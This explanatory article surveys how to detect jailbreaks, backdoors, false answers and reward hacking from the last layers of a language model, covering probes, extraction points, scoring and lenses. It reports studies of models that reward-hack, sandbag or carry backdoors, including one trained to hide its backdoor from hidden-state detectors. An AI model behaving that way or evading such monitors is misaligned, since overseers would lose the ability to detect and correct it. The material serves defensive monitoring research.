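# Detecting abnormal behaviour from the last layers of a language model

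## Hidden states, representation engineering and behavioural anomalies

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the network computes long lists of numbers that encode the text so far. Representation engineering is the study of these numbers. Researchers look for patterns in them that accompany a property such as honesty or harmfulness, and use the patterns to monitor the model or change its output. One use is to detect abnormal behaviour, such as a chatbot giving instructions that its developer trained it to refuse. Many such detectors use numbers from the network's last few layers, the ones nearest the output.

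An alternative to inspecting hidden states is to check the finished text. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* that most such methods need the complete output, which is too late for an operator who wants to stop a harmful reply before anyone sees it. The text can also look fine when something is wrong. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) study models whose answers seem helpful while exploiting a flaw in the training objective. Inspecting hidden states requires access to the model's internals, so a customer who reaches a model only through a company's text interface cannot do it. Most published work uses open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, whose parameters anyone can download.

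### From one token to the next

A language model turns a prompt into a prediction through a computation called the forward pass, which begins with a lookup. The model stores one vector (a list of d numbers), called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. In the prompt "The capital of France is", the last token, "is", has the same embedding as it would in any other sentence.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents what happens next as a running sum. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, and each layer adds two updates to it.

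The attention update brings in information from other positions. For "is" and for every token before it, the layer computes a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and then adds a weighted mixture of those tokens' transformed vectors to the stream. This is how something about "France" can reach the position of "is". Several such mechanisms, called attention heads, run side by side in each layer, and none of them can use tokens that come later in the text. The feedforward update works on one position alone. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. With h(ℓ) for the vector after layer ℓ and m(ℓ) for the value halfway through the layer:

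m(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1) at this and all earlier positions)

h(ℓ) = m(ℓ) + Feedforward(m(ℓ))

Modern models also normalise the vector (rescale it to a standard size) before each of the two steps, but the stream itself remains a plain sum.

The vector h(ℓ) is the token's hidden state after layer ℓ. A 32-layer model processing a 100-token prompt produces 3,200 hidden states. They are a natural place to look for abnormal behaviour because the residual stream is the only channel between the model's components across layers and positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out formally. Anything an early layer computes and a late layer uses has to pass through some hidden state, though not necessarily the last token's.

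After the last layer, L, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole step in one line:

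p(next token) = softmax(W · Norm(h(L))), where W is the unembedding matrix

If the vocabulary held only "Paris", "Lyon" and "the", with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Ferrando and colleagues leave the final normalisation out of their equations, but it rescales the vector that the unembedding matrix receives, so anyone working with the last layer has to account for it.

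### Reading representations

The term representation engineering comes from *Representation Engineering*, an October 2023 paper by Zou, Phan and colleagues. They define it as an approach to transparency that treats representations as the basic unit of analysis and aims to understand and control how a network represents high-level concepts such as honesty. They divide it into reading, which locates a concept's representation inside the network, and control, which alters representations to change the output. Detecting abnormal behaviour requires only reading. Before the paper appeared, Azaria and Mitchell had trained classifiers on hidden layers to judge whether a statement was true, and Turner and colleagues had steered models by adding vectors to their activations.

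Zou and colleagues contrast their approach with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network into circuits. A researcher who traces a circuit looks for how information passes between specific components, for example when a model completes "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A researcher who reads representations instead collects hidden states from honest and dishonest replies and checks whether the two sets differ systematically. Zou and colleagues argue that circuits take a great deal of manual work to find, and that networks often keep functioning after an entire layer is removed, which is hard to reconcile with a pure circuit account. They also concede that reading representations establishes only a correlation. A correlation is enough for a detector if it still holds on the data the detector is used on.

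*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes concepts, which are static properties such as truthfulness; functions, which are things a model does, such as seeking power or answering in Spanish; and tasks, which are particular user requests. The difference between concepts and functions matters for detection because a model that summarises a crime novel has to represent immorality without doing anything immoral. Zou and colleagues found that vectors extracted for the function tracked a model's inclination to act immorally better than vectors extracted for the concept.

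Most reading methods are linear. They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, so that a weighted sum of the d numbers measures how strongly the concept is present. Bartoszcze and colleagues find good evidence that some features work this way, but much weaker evidence that all do. One exception they cite is a game-playing model that represented the board in a highly non-linear way.

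The commonest linear tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states while leaving the model itself unchanged. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the standard form:

p(abnormal) = σ(w · u)

Here u is the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, w is a list of d weights, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w. In that study, "abnormal" means a false answer, and the probe can use the hidden state from either before the model writes the answer or after the model has processed it.

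### Kinds of abnormal behaviour

A behavioural anomaly is any behaviour outside what the operator has defined as normal. The definition is deliberately relative, because a cocktail recipe that would be normal from a general assistant would be odd from a bank's help desk. Research has concentrated on a few cases.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it was supposed to refuse. Some jailbreaks are role-playing templates that anyone can write, and others are strings of near-gibberish that an optimisation program finds and the attacker appends to the request. In a backdoor attack, someone with access to the training data or the weights plants a trigger, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears in a prompt. False answers, usually called hallucinations, mostly occur without an attacker. Zhou and colleagues tested one detection method on all three and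 report average accuracies of 97% for jailbreaks, 92% for backdoors and 83% for false answers. This order is plausible, because a false answer can follow an ordinary question.

Off-topic replies are a milder problem. In *Conversational Context Classification*, Pan (2026) used 20 example statements to define normal conversation as conversation about artificial intelligence. Pan then tested whether a detector could distinguish a question about the parts of a neural network from a request for a margarita recipe.

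Reward hacking arises in training, when a model learns to score well on its trainers' measure while defeating the measure's purpose, for instance by padding an answer because the grader favours length. Deception is harder to define. Zou and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, which means that a model's statements agree with the facts, from honesty, which means that they agree with what the model internally represents as true. A false answer may therefore come from ignorance or dishonesty, and fact-checking it cannot show which.

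Some research looks for abnormal behaviour in a whole model before deployment, rather than in individual replies. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses one procedure to look for backdoors, reward hacking, deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) and censorship of particular topics. It found some signal for all four, strong for the backdoors and modest for the censorship in released Chinese models.

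### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector scores a test set of ten replies, four abnormal and six normal. The abnormal replies score 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. The normal ones score 0.70, 0.50, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The operator sets a threshold of 0.55 and flags every reply above it.

The detector then catches three of the four abnormal replies, a true-positive rate of 75%. It also flags one of the six normal replies, a false-positive rate of about 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.28 catches all four abnormal replies and raises the false-positive rate to 33%.

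Each threshold gives a different pair of rates, so researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, there are 4 × 6 = 24 ways to pair an abnormal reply with a normal one, and the abnormal reply scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 0.875.

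None of these numbers depends on how rare anomalies are, so they can make a detector look better than it is. If one reply in 1,000 is abnormal, the detector above, with its threshold at 0.55, raises about 167 false alarms per 1,000 replies and has a three-in-four chance of catching the one abnormal reply. Accuracy is even more misleading, because a detector that never flags anything would be right 99.9% of the time. Small test sets also make the measured rates imprecise. Pan's final test had ten off-topic questions, so each miss lowers the true-positive rate by ten percentage points.

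### Input, internal state and behaviour

A high AUROC also doesn't show what the detector has picked up. *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring* (Carranza, Pai and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of anomaly. The input can be unusual. The relation between input and output can be unusual, as when a backdoored model gives a bizarre reply to a mundane request. Or the input and output can both look ordinary while the model arrives at the output for abnormal reasons. Detecting the third kind is called mechanistic anomaly detection, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that in principle it may not require a deep description of the mechanism involved.

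Hidden states carry traces of all of these at once, so a detector fitted to one can easily respond to another. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on last-layer hidden states to separate malicious from harmless prompts, and the probes classified more than 98% correctly on data like the training data. They then tested harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these, although only the wording was unusual. Pan's margarita question raises a related doubt. The question itself is off-topic, so flagging it is not evidence about whether the model's reply would stray.

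A jailbroken model can comply with a request that it internally represents as harmful. Zou and colleagues extracted a direction for harmfulness from Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, and then attacked the model with an optimised suffix that got past its refusals in the vast majority of cases. The direction still distinguished harmful from harmless requests with over 90% accuracy. A monitor built on that direction would flag a harmful request whether the model refused or obeyed, so it could help detect attacks but could not count the successful ones. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) has much the same limitation, because it compares the hidden states of jailbreak prompts with those of benign ones and so labels the prompt rather than the model's response.

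Similarly, in one of Zou and colleagues' demonstrations, their lie detector reacted to an honest answer. The model answered that it would admit to a bad grade, and the detector reacted to its passing remark that it might be tempting to claim a better one.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the cleanest attempt to detect abnormal reasons separately from abnormal answers, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained the name Bob. On some questions, the faulty rule also gives the right answer. Their best detector, which could also use unlabelled test cases, averaged an AUROC of 0.93 on those questions and 0.96 on questions where the answers differ. The models' answers cannot explain the 0.93, but the names might, because they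 also affect the hidden states. When the researchers used 16 names of each kind instead of one and tested on names that were new to the detector, detection got worse on many tasks, sometimes much worse.

Detectors that rely on hidden states can also miss abnormal behaviour. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) includes a backdoored model whose training also penalised hidden states that would reveal the backdoor. The backdoor worked every time, and every baseline detector that relied on hidden states did worse than before.

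Holding the input fixed removes part of the ambiguity. Wilhelm and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then gave both the same prompts, so a detector could not use the prompts to tell the copies apart. However, they labelled the training data by which copy had produced each hidden state, not by whether the reply showed reward hacking. They had to check the replies separately, using GPT-4o as a judge.

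## How hidden-state vectors are extracted

Two research teams can use the same model, prompts and kind of classifier and still train their detectors on very different vectors. Each team has to choose which layer or layers to read, where inside a layer to read, which token or tokens to use, and how to combine and scale the resulting vectors. The software can also cause differences. Many researchers run open models through Hugging Face's Transformers library, and some of its conventions are easy to get wrong.

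### Where in the layer

Most detectors use the residual stream at the end of a layer, h(ℓ), but each layer also produces several intermediate vectors. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes eight extraction points per layer: the outputs of the two normalisations, the attention output, the stream after the attention update, three stages of the feedforward step (after its first matrix, its non-linear function and its second matrix), and the stream at the end of the layer.

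A layer's attention and feedforward outputs hold only that layer's contribution to the residual stream. If the last layer adds something unusual when the prompt is a jailbreak, the change should stand out more in that layer's output than in the stream, which sums over 32 layers. But something that layer 20 added may be present only in the stream.

Zhou and colleagues extracted the attention and feedforward outputs separately from the last layer of Llama-2-7b-chat, using 400 pairs of normal and jailbreak queries and similar sets of false answers and backdoor triggers. A normal query and a jailbreak were on average about twice as far apart as two normal queries (a correlation-based distance of 0.333 against 0.167). The feedforward outputs tended to form tighter clusters than the attention outputs, most noticeably for false answers.

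Odonnat and colleagues ran more than 144,000 probing evaluations on vision and language models. Choosing both the best layer and the best extraction point improved accuracy considerably more than choosing the best layer but always using the residual stream. For language models, a good fixed choice was the output of the second normalisation (the input to the feedforward step) 60% of the way through the model. Their tasks were ordinary classification rather than anomaly detection, so the results are a reason to try other extraction points but don't show that the same one would work best for detecting anomalies.

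The choice of vector also affects the size of the detector's input. In Llama-2-7B, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token, but the feedforward step expands the vector to 11,008 numbers before shrinking it again, according to Hugging Face's *Llama 2*. A detector that reads the expanded vector therefore has 2.7 times as many inputs.

At the end of the last layer there is one more decision, whether to take the vector before or after the final normalisation. In Hugging Face's code for Llama, the normalisation divides the vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight g:

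Norm(h) = g · h / √(mean of h²)

The division gives every vector the same length, √d, which is 64 for a width of 4,096. If abnormal prompts produce unusually long vectors, a detector can use that length only by reading the vector before normalisation. The argument for reading it afterwards is that the unembedding matrix receives the normalised vector. *interpreting GPT*, a post that decodes GPT-2's intermediate layers into words, takes its activations partway through normalisation, after the division but before the multiplication by learned weights.

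### Which layers

When a user asks for hidden states, the Transformers library returns one entry for the embedding and one for each layer, as Hugging Face's *Model outputs* documents. A 32-layer model therefore returns 33 entries, and entry 0 is the embedding. Other researchers leave out the embedding and number the layers from 0, so "layer 31" can mean the last layer or the one before it.

| Position in a 32-layer model | Entry in Transformers | Number if layers start at 0 |
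|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | none |
| First layer | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth from last | 29 | 28 |
| Last layer | 32 | 31 |

Layer numbers also need care when depth is given as a percentage. Odonnat and colleagues number the layers from 0 and convert a depth of p% in a model with L layers by multiplying p/100 by L − 1 and rounding down. For 60% depth and 32 layers, this gives 0.6 × 31 = 18.6, so the layer is 18. This is the nineteenth layer, and its hidden state is entry 19 in Transformers. Someone who took entry 18 would read the wrong layer. Neighbouring hidden states differ by only one layer's update, so the mistake might reduce accuracy only slightly and go unnoticed.

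Hugging Face warns that the final entry in the list of hidden states does not always match the separate output that Transformers calls the last hidden state, because some models normalise or otherwise process the vector before returning it. In the forum question *Last layer hidden state*, a user gets 13 entries from the 12-layer GPT-2 and asks whether the last one comes before or after the final normalisation.

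One way to check whether the final hidden-state entry is already normalised is to multiply it by the unembedding matrix and compare the result with the logits that the model returns. If the model computes its logits in the standard way, a match means that the entry is already normalised. Anyone who takes "the last four layers" may therefore get three raw vectors and one normalised vector on a different scale.

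Reading the other extraction points requires a forward hook, a function that copies the output of a chosen part of the network each time that part runs. Recent versions of Transformers also use hooks for the standard hidden states, and Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* explains how to point them at other components. A researcher can use a hook on the last layer to collect the vector before the final normalisation, regardless of what the library returns by default.

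Older versions of the library have a bug that could corrupt the hidden states a monitor collects on a busy server. They captured hidden states by temporarily replacing parts of the running model, so two simultaneous requests could interfere with each other. *Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation* (Cyrilvallez, 2026) fixed this, and describes the outputs its test script collected before the fix as "fully random". The maintainers did not add the fix to version 4. In the new version, concurrent requests are still unsafe if the operator compiles the model for speed.

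### Which tokens

A detector usually needs one vector per prompt or reply. The simplest option is to take it from the last token of the prompt. Only this token's hidden state can draw on the whole prompt, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. In a chat model, the last token is often a formatting marker that ends the user's turn or opens the model's turn. The marker has the same embedding in every prompt, so any difference between two prompts' hidden states there comes from the earlier text or from the marker's position. Because the vector is taken at this marker, the detector must use the same chat format in operation as in training.

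The last prompt token's state is computed before the model writes any of its answer, so a detector can use it to predict abnormal behaviour, and an operator can block the request before any text appears. This prediction is limited because models usually pick tokens with some randomness, and the same prompt can lead to different replies. If a model complies with a certain jailbreak in three attempts out of ten, the last prompt token's state is still the same in all ten, apart from rounding errors. No detector could use that state to tell in which three attempts the model will comply. At best, it could estimate the 30% risk.

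Some jailbreak filters use the hidden-state vectors of the last k prompt tokens instead of only the final one. This lets the classifier use relevant information that may be a few positions earlier, and it multiplies the amount of data by k.

The hidden states of generated tokens reflect the model's behaviour as it unfolds. Once two replies to the same prompt diverge, their hidden states diverge too, so a detector can in principle distinguish a reply that complies from one that refuses. However, unless the operator holds text back, the user may read part of the reply before the detector scores it.

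According to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the Transformers function that generates text returns hidden states as one entry per generated token, each containing one entry per layer. The first token's entry covers the whole prompt. Later ones normally cover a single position, because the library caches earlier computations instead of repeating them.

The entries are also one token behind the reply. Suppose the model replies with three tokens, "I", "can't" and "help". The first entry ends with the state of the last prompt token, from which the model chose "I". The second holds the state of "I", from which it chose "can't", and the third holds the state of "can't", from which it chose "help". No entry holds the state of "help", because the model stopped without processing it.

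The state that led to a token and the state of the token are therefore different vectors. A reply to the forum post *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs* describes an informal check on a small Qwen model, in which the cosine similarity between the two was only moderate. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This difference alone could make a detector fitted to one kind of state perform badly on the other.

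A researcher who already has the finished replies can get all the hidden states by running the model once over each prompt and reply together. No hidden state depends on later tokens, so this reproduces the states from generation, apart from rounding, and adds the missing state at the end. This works for building a training set but not for stopping a reply halfway.

The remaining option is to average over tokens. Odonnat and colleagues average over all text tokens but leave out special ones, such as the markers for the beginning and end of a text. One good reason to leave these out is that the first token's vector can be extremely long, which *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* confirms in GPT-2. If the first of 50 vectors is 100 times as long as each of the others, it contributes more than twice as much to the average as the other 49 combined. In GPT-2, however, the first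 token's vector grows sharply in the early or middle layers and shrinks back towards its original length in the final ones, so the problem should be milder for detectors that use the last layers.

Averaging the hidden-state vectors across a reply's tokens makes the result less dependent on any single token, but it dilutes brief anomalies. Twenty harmful tokens in a 500-token reply make up 4% of the average.

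To process several prompts at once, software adds meaningless padding tokens to the shorter ones. If the padding is on the right, the last position of a short prompt is a padding token, so a program that takes the last position collects a useless vector. Odonnat and colleagues also exclude padding from their averages.

### Combining layers

The hidden state from a single layer goes directly into the detector. If researchers use several layers, they can join the vectors end to end (concatenation), average them, or fit a separate detector to each layer and combine the scores.

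The running sum makes it possible to work out what averaging does. Write u(ℓ) for everything that layer ℓ adds to the stream. The average of the last four hidden states in a 32-layer model, all taken before the final normalisation, is then:

[h(29) + h(30) + h(31) + h(32)] / 4 = h(29) + ¾·u(30) + ½·u(31) + ¼·u(32)

Averaging the last layers' hidden states gives the least weight to what the final layer added. This is an odd choice if the layers were picked because they are close to the output.

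Concatenating the vectors from several layers preserves all the information in them. A linear probe on the joined vectors can apply one set of weights to h(32) and the negatives of those weights to h(31), so that it reads only their difference, u(32). It cannot split u(32) into its attention and feedforward parts, because that requires the residual stream's value halfway through the layer. Concatenating four layers of Llama-2-7B gives a linear probe 16,384 weights to learn. With only a few hundred labelled examples, it can usually find weights that fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers limit this overfitting by penalising large weights or by reducing the number of dimensions first.

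Using a separate detector for each layer keeps each problem smaller and shows which layer triggered an alert. The rule for combining their scores affects the error rate. If four detectors each flag 1% of normal replies and the operator acts whenever any of them fires, the combined false-positive rate is between 1% and 4%, depending on how often they wrongly flag the same replies. Averaging the scores and setting a single threshold avoids this, but weak signals in three layers may then mask a strong one in the fourth.

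Researchers can also use data to choose the layers. Zhou and colleagues average each layer's features separately over normal and abnormal inputs, then compute the cosine similarity between the two averages. They rank attention and feedforward outputs separately and keep those with the lowest similarity. One classifier then receives features from the selected layers, based on how many neurons activate and how strongly. The ranking takes little compute, but it compares only averages. A layer with clearly different averages could still be a poor choice if individual cases vary so much that the two groups overlap.

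Searching for the best place to put a probe requires data that the final test does not use. A model with 32 layers and eight extraction points per layer has 256 possible places, and the best of 256 scores on a small test set will be partly luck. Odonnat and colleagues call the gains from their best locations "oracle" gains because they used the test results to find those locations.

### Scaling and dimension reduction

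Each layer adds to the residual stream, so hidden states often get longer with depth. In the same informal check on the Qwen model, middle-layer and final-layer states had very different lengths. Within a single vector, a few coordinates can also be much larger than the rest. The differences in length and the large coordinates are both a problem for any method that measures distance.

Suppose a hidden state had only two coordinates. Across normal replies, the first averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the second averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A reply at (110, 0) is ordinary, since it is one standard deviation from the average, while a reply at (100, 0.5) is unusual, since it is five standard deviations away. But the ordinary reply is 10 units from the average and the unusual one is only 0.5 units away, so a detector based on raw distance would rank the ordinary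 reply as more abnormal.

Standardisation corrects this by rescaling every coordinate j:

z(j) = (x(j) − mean(j)) / standard deviation(j)

The distances become 1 for the ordinary reply and 5 for the strange one. Odonnat and colleagues standardise this way before fitting the probes on their vision models. The model's own normalisation instead rescales each vector using only that vector's coordinates, so a dominant coordinate stays dominant, at least until the learned weights are applied.

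The means and standard deviations have to come from the training data, using only normal examples for a one-class detector, and then stay fixed. If a program recalculated them for each new batch, a batch made up entirely of jailbreaks would be centred on zero and look normal. A drawback of standardisation is that it enlarges coordinates that barely vary, some of which may contain only noise.

A linear probe is less sensitive to scale because it can give a small coordinate a large weight. But a penalty on large weights, used when there are too many coordinates for the data, discourages this and makes scale matter again. If layers are concatenated without standardising, those with the longest vectors tend to dominate.

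Principal component analysis is the usual way to reduce the number of dimensions. It finds the direction along which the training vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The researcher keeps the first few dozen directions and describes each vector by its position along them. A set of 400 training vectors has at most 399 such directions, however many coordinates the original vectors have.

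Reducing the number of coordinates helps most with methods that model how coordinates vary together. Going from 16,384 coordinates to 50 directions cuts the number of variances and covariances from about 134 million, far too many to estimate from a few hundred examples, to 1,275. However, principal component analysis ignores the labels and keeps the directions that vary most, which might reflect topic or length. If the abnormal behaviour appears along a direction that hardly varies in the training data, the analysis will discard it.

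### An example with Llama-2-7B

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of width 4,096. The following pseudocode fits a detector to the last four layers at the last prompt token, and then applies it to a new prompt:

```
function extract(prompt):
    tokens = chat_format(prompt)
    states = model(tokens, output_hidden_states = True).hidden_states
    p = position of the last token that is not padding
    # entry 0 is the embedding; entry 32 may already be normalised
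    return join(states[29][p], states[30][p],
                states[31][p], states[32][p])    # 16,384 numbers

X = [extract(prompt) for each training prompt], as 32-bit numbers
mean, sd = mean and standard deviation of each column of X
detector = fit((X - mean) / sd, labels)    # no labels if one-class

score = detector((extract(new_prompt) - mean) / sd)
```

To monitor a reply as the model writes it, the same function would run on the hidden states at each new token. A detector used this way should also be trained on generated tokens, because their states may differ systematically from those of a marker at the end of the prompt.

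The conversion to 32-bit numbers prevents overflow. Models usually run in a 16-bit format, and in one common version, float16, the largest finite value is 65,504. The square of 256 is 65,536, so a standard deviation computed in float16 can come out as infinity if a coordinate is that large. Hugging Face's code for Llama makes the same conversion before computing the root mean square.

Sixteen bits per number are enough for storage. Four layers give 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 numbers per token, which take up 32 KiB at two bytes each. Keeping all 33 entries would take 264 KiB per token. For 10,000 prompts, the last four layers at the last prompt token take about 330 megabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory. Storing the same four layers for every token of 10,000 replies, each 500 tokens long, takes about 164 gigabytes. A live monitor doesn't need to store any of this, because it can score each vector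 and then discard it.

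## Why the last layers are close to the output

The usual argument for reading the last layers is that a hidden state there has only a few updates left before the model predicts the next token, so it should be a good guide to that token. Whether it is also a good guide to the model's behaviour over the next hundred tokens depends on what information the last layers learn to represent during training.

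### From the final state to a preference

Let u(k), as before, stand for everything that layer k adds to the residual stream at one position. The stream is a running sum, so the final state equals any earlier state plus the updates still to come:

h(L) = h(ℓ) + u(ℓ+1) + … + u(L)

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) uses this form to treat each layer as a correction to a provisional prediction.

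The unembedding matrix W has one row for each token in the vocabulary. If w(a) is the row for token a and n is the normalised final state, the logit for a is w(a) · n. The total in the softmax is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two tokens:

log [p(a) / p(b)] = logit(a) − logit(b) = [w(a) − w(b)] · n

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the numbers in n, so the difference between the logits of any two next tokens is a linear function of the normalised final state. In the earlier example, the logit of "Paris" is 2 higher than that of "Lyon", which makes "Paris" about 7.4 (e²) times as probable as "Lyon".

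A linear probe also computes a weighted sum. A probe on the normalised final state can therefore recover exactly whether a chat model is more likely to open its reply with "Sure" or "Sorry", because the right weights are the difference between those tokens' rows of W. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) appeal to this linear structure in *HSF*, which builds a jailbreak filter on last-layer states. But the derivation covers only preferences between next tokens, so experiments are needed to establish whether "this prompt is a jailbreak" also corresponds to a direction.

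Much of this also holds before normalisation. A linear probe can absorb Llama's learned normalisation weights into its own, and dividing by the root mean square changes the size of the gap between two tokens' scores but not its sign. The probe can therefore determine which token scores higher when applied to the raw state, but the size of the gap also depends on the vector's length.

Researchers use the same sum to trace a prediction back to particular layers. In direct logit attribution, they multiply one layer's update, instead of the whole stream, by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens that layer made more likely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains this method and presents the final logit as linear in the summed layer outputs. The relationship is linear only if the normalisation's divisor is held fixed, because every layer's update also changes the divisor.

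### How much the remaining layers can change

Suppose that "Sorry" leads "Sure" by 5 after layer 30 of a 32-layer model, measured before the division, and that no layer can change the gap by more than 2. The last two layers can then change the gap by at most 4, so they cannot reverse it. If the lead had been 5 after layer 29, the three remaining layers could have reversed it.

Fewer remaining updates leave less room for change as long as the updates don't get larger, but near the end they often do. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured the length of each layer's update relative to the length of the stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) similarly found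 that feedforward outputs grew longer towards the end in 16 smaller models.

Lad and colleagues also deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones, without retraining. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions, and changes to the first and final layers did the most damage. In some models, swapping the last two layers spread the probability so widely over the vocabulary that the prediction became nearly useless, though GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

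So a state one layer below the output can still be some distance from it. A detector that reads "the last four layers" may therefore be using states that differ from each other more than four neighbouring states in the middle of the model would.

### Decoding the intermediate states

The logit lens gives a more direct way to check how close an intermediate state is to the output. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to an earlier hidden state, as if all the remaining updates were zero:

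LogitLens(h(ℓ)) = W · Norm(h(ℓ))

This gives a score for every possible next token at every layer. In the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the predictions were usually close to the final prediction well before the last layer. After the text "GPT-3, an aut", one intermediate layer scored "oreceptor" highest, and later layers scored the correct "oregressive" highest. But in a passage that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top prediction only in the very last layers.

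A model could compute the same outputs while rotating its vectors at every layer, which would turn the lens's intermediate readings into gibberish. Nostalgebraist argues that the lens still works because the running sum makes it easy for a layer to leave the vector mostly unchanged, and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) favours many small changes over a few big ones. The effect is limited, because training never requires intermediate states to be readable through the unembedding matrix. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, gives this as a reason early readings can be poorly calibrated, and restricts its analysis to the last ten layers.

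Belrose and colleagues found that the lens can fail badly. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, two open models, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the token the model had just read instead of a plausible continuation. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also systematically favoured some tokens. Its predictions, averaged over many texts, differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. KL divergence is zero for identical distributions. For comparison, the corresponding difference between the final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters was 0.0068 bits.

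Their remedy, the tuned lens, first passes the hidden state through a learned translator, consisting of a matrix A(ℓ) and a vector b(ℓ) for each layer:

TunedLens(h(ℓ)) = W · Norm(A(ℓ) · h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))

The vector b(ℓ) accounts for the average contribution of the remaining layers, which the logit lens treats as zero. The matrix A(ℓ) converts the state from the coordinates used at layer ℓ to those used at the end. Training adjusts only the translators, to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final distribution. Because the target is this distribution rather than the correct next token, training does not reward a translator for predicting text better than the model does.

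The tuned lens produced sensible predictions from early layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens produced none before layer 21. Belrose and colleagues also looked for the directions that most affected the lens's predictions. Removing these directions from the model's hidden states tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too, which is evidence that the lens uses some of the same information as the model. Tuned lens translators trained on LLaMA-13B also worked well on Vicuna-13B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA. On a dataset of conversations, they did about as well as translators trained on Vicuna itself. Belrose and colleagues also used the sequence of predictions across layers to detect malicious prompts.

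The tuned lens weakens one argument for putting a detector in the last layers. If the logit lens produces nonsense at layer 15, the information may be missing or encoded in different coordinates. A probe trained at layer 15 learns weights for that layer, so the layer's coordinates don't have to match those of the unembedding matrix.

Neither lens fully describes a hidden state. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10. Information that the model uses later may also never appear as a top-ranked token.

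### Stages of inference

Lad and colleagues propose that models process a token in four stages. They base this on patterns they saw across five model families, with sizes from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Stage | Approximate position | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First few layers | Combine nearby tokens into words and names |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Build up features of meaning |
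| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turn the features into candidate next tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Remove features that add noise to the prediction |

Much of the evidence for the last two stages comes from individual neurons in the feedforward step. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activity, to the residual stream. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens the neuron promotes or suppresses. Neurons that strongly promote a few tokens begin to appear around the middle of the model and are most common at about 85% of its depth. In the final layers, neurons that strongly suppress a few tokens outnumber them.

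Lad and colleagues then tested models that ran a block of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half made the predictions more confident, which is consistent with the sharpening account. They also trained probes on 32 of these promoting and suppressing neurons to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that combined several neurons were occasionally more accurate than the model's own top prediction. The late layers can therefore contain information, even about the next token, that the model's output doesn't fully reflect.

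The boundaries between stages are approximate. Several stages can happen in the same layer, and the processing of a given token may not follow the average pattern.

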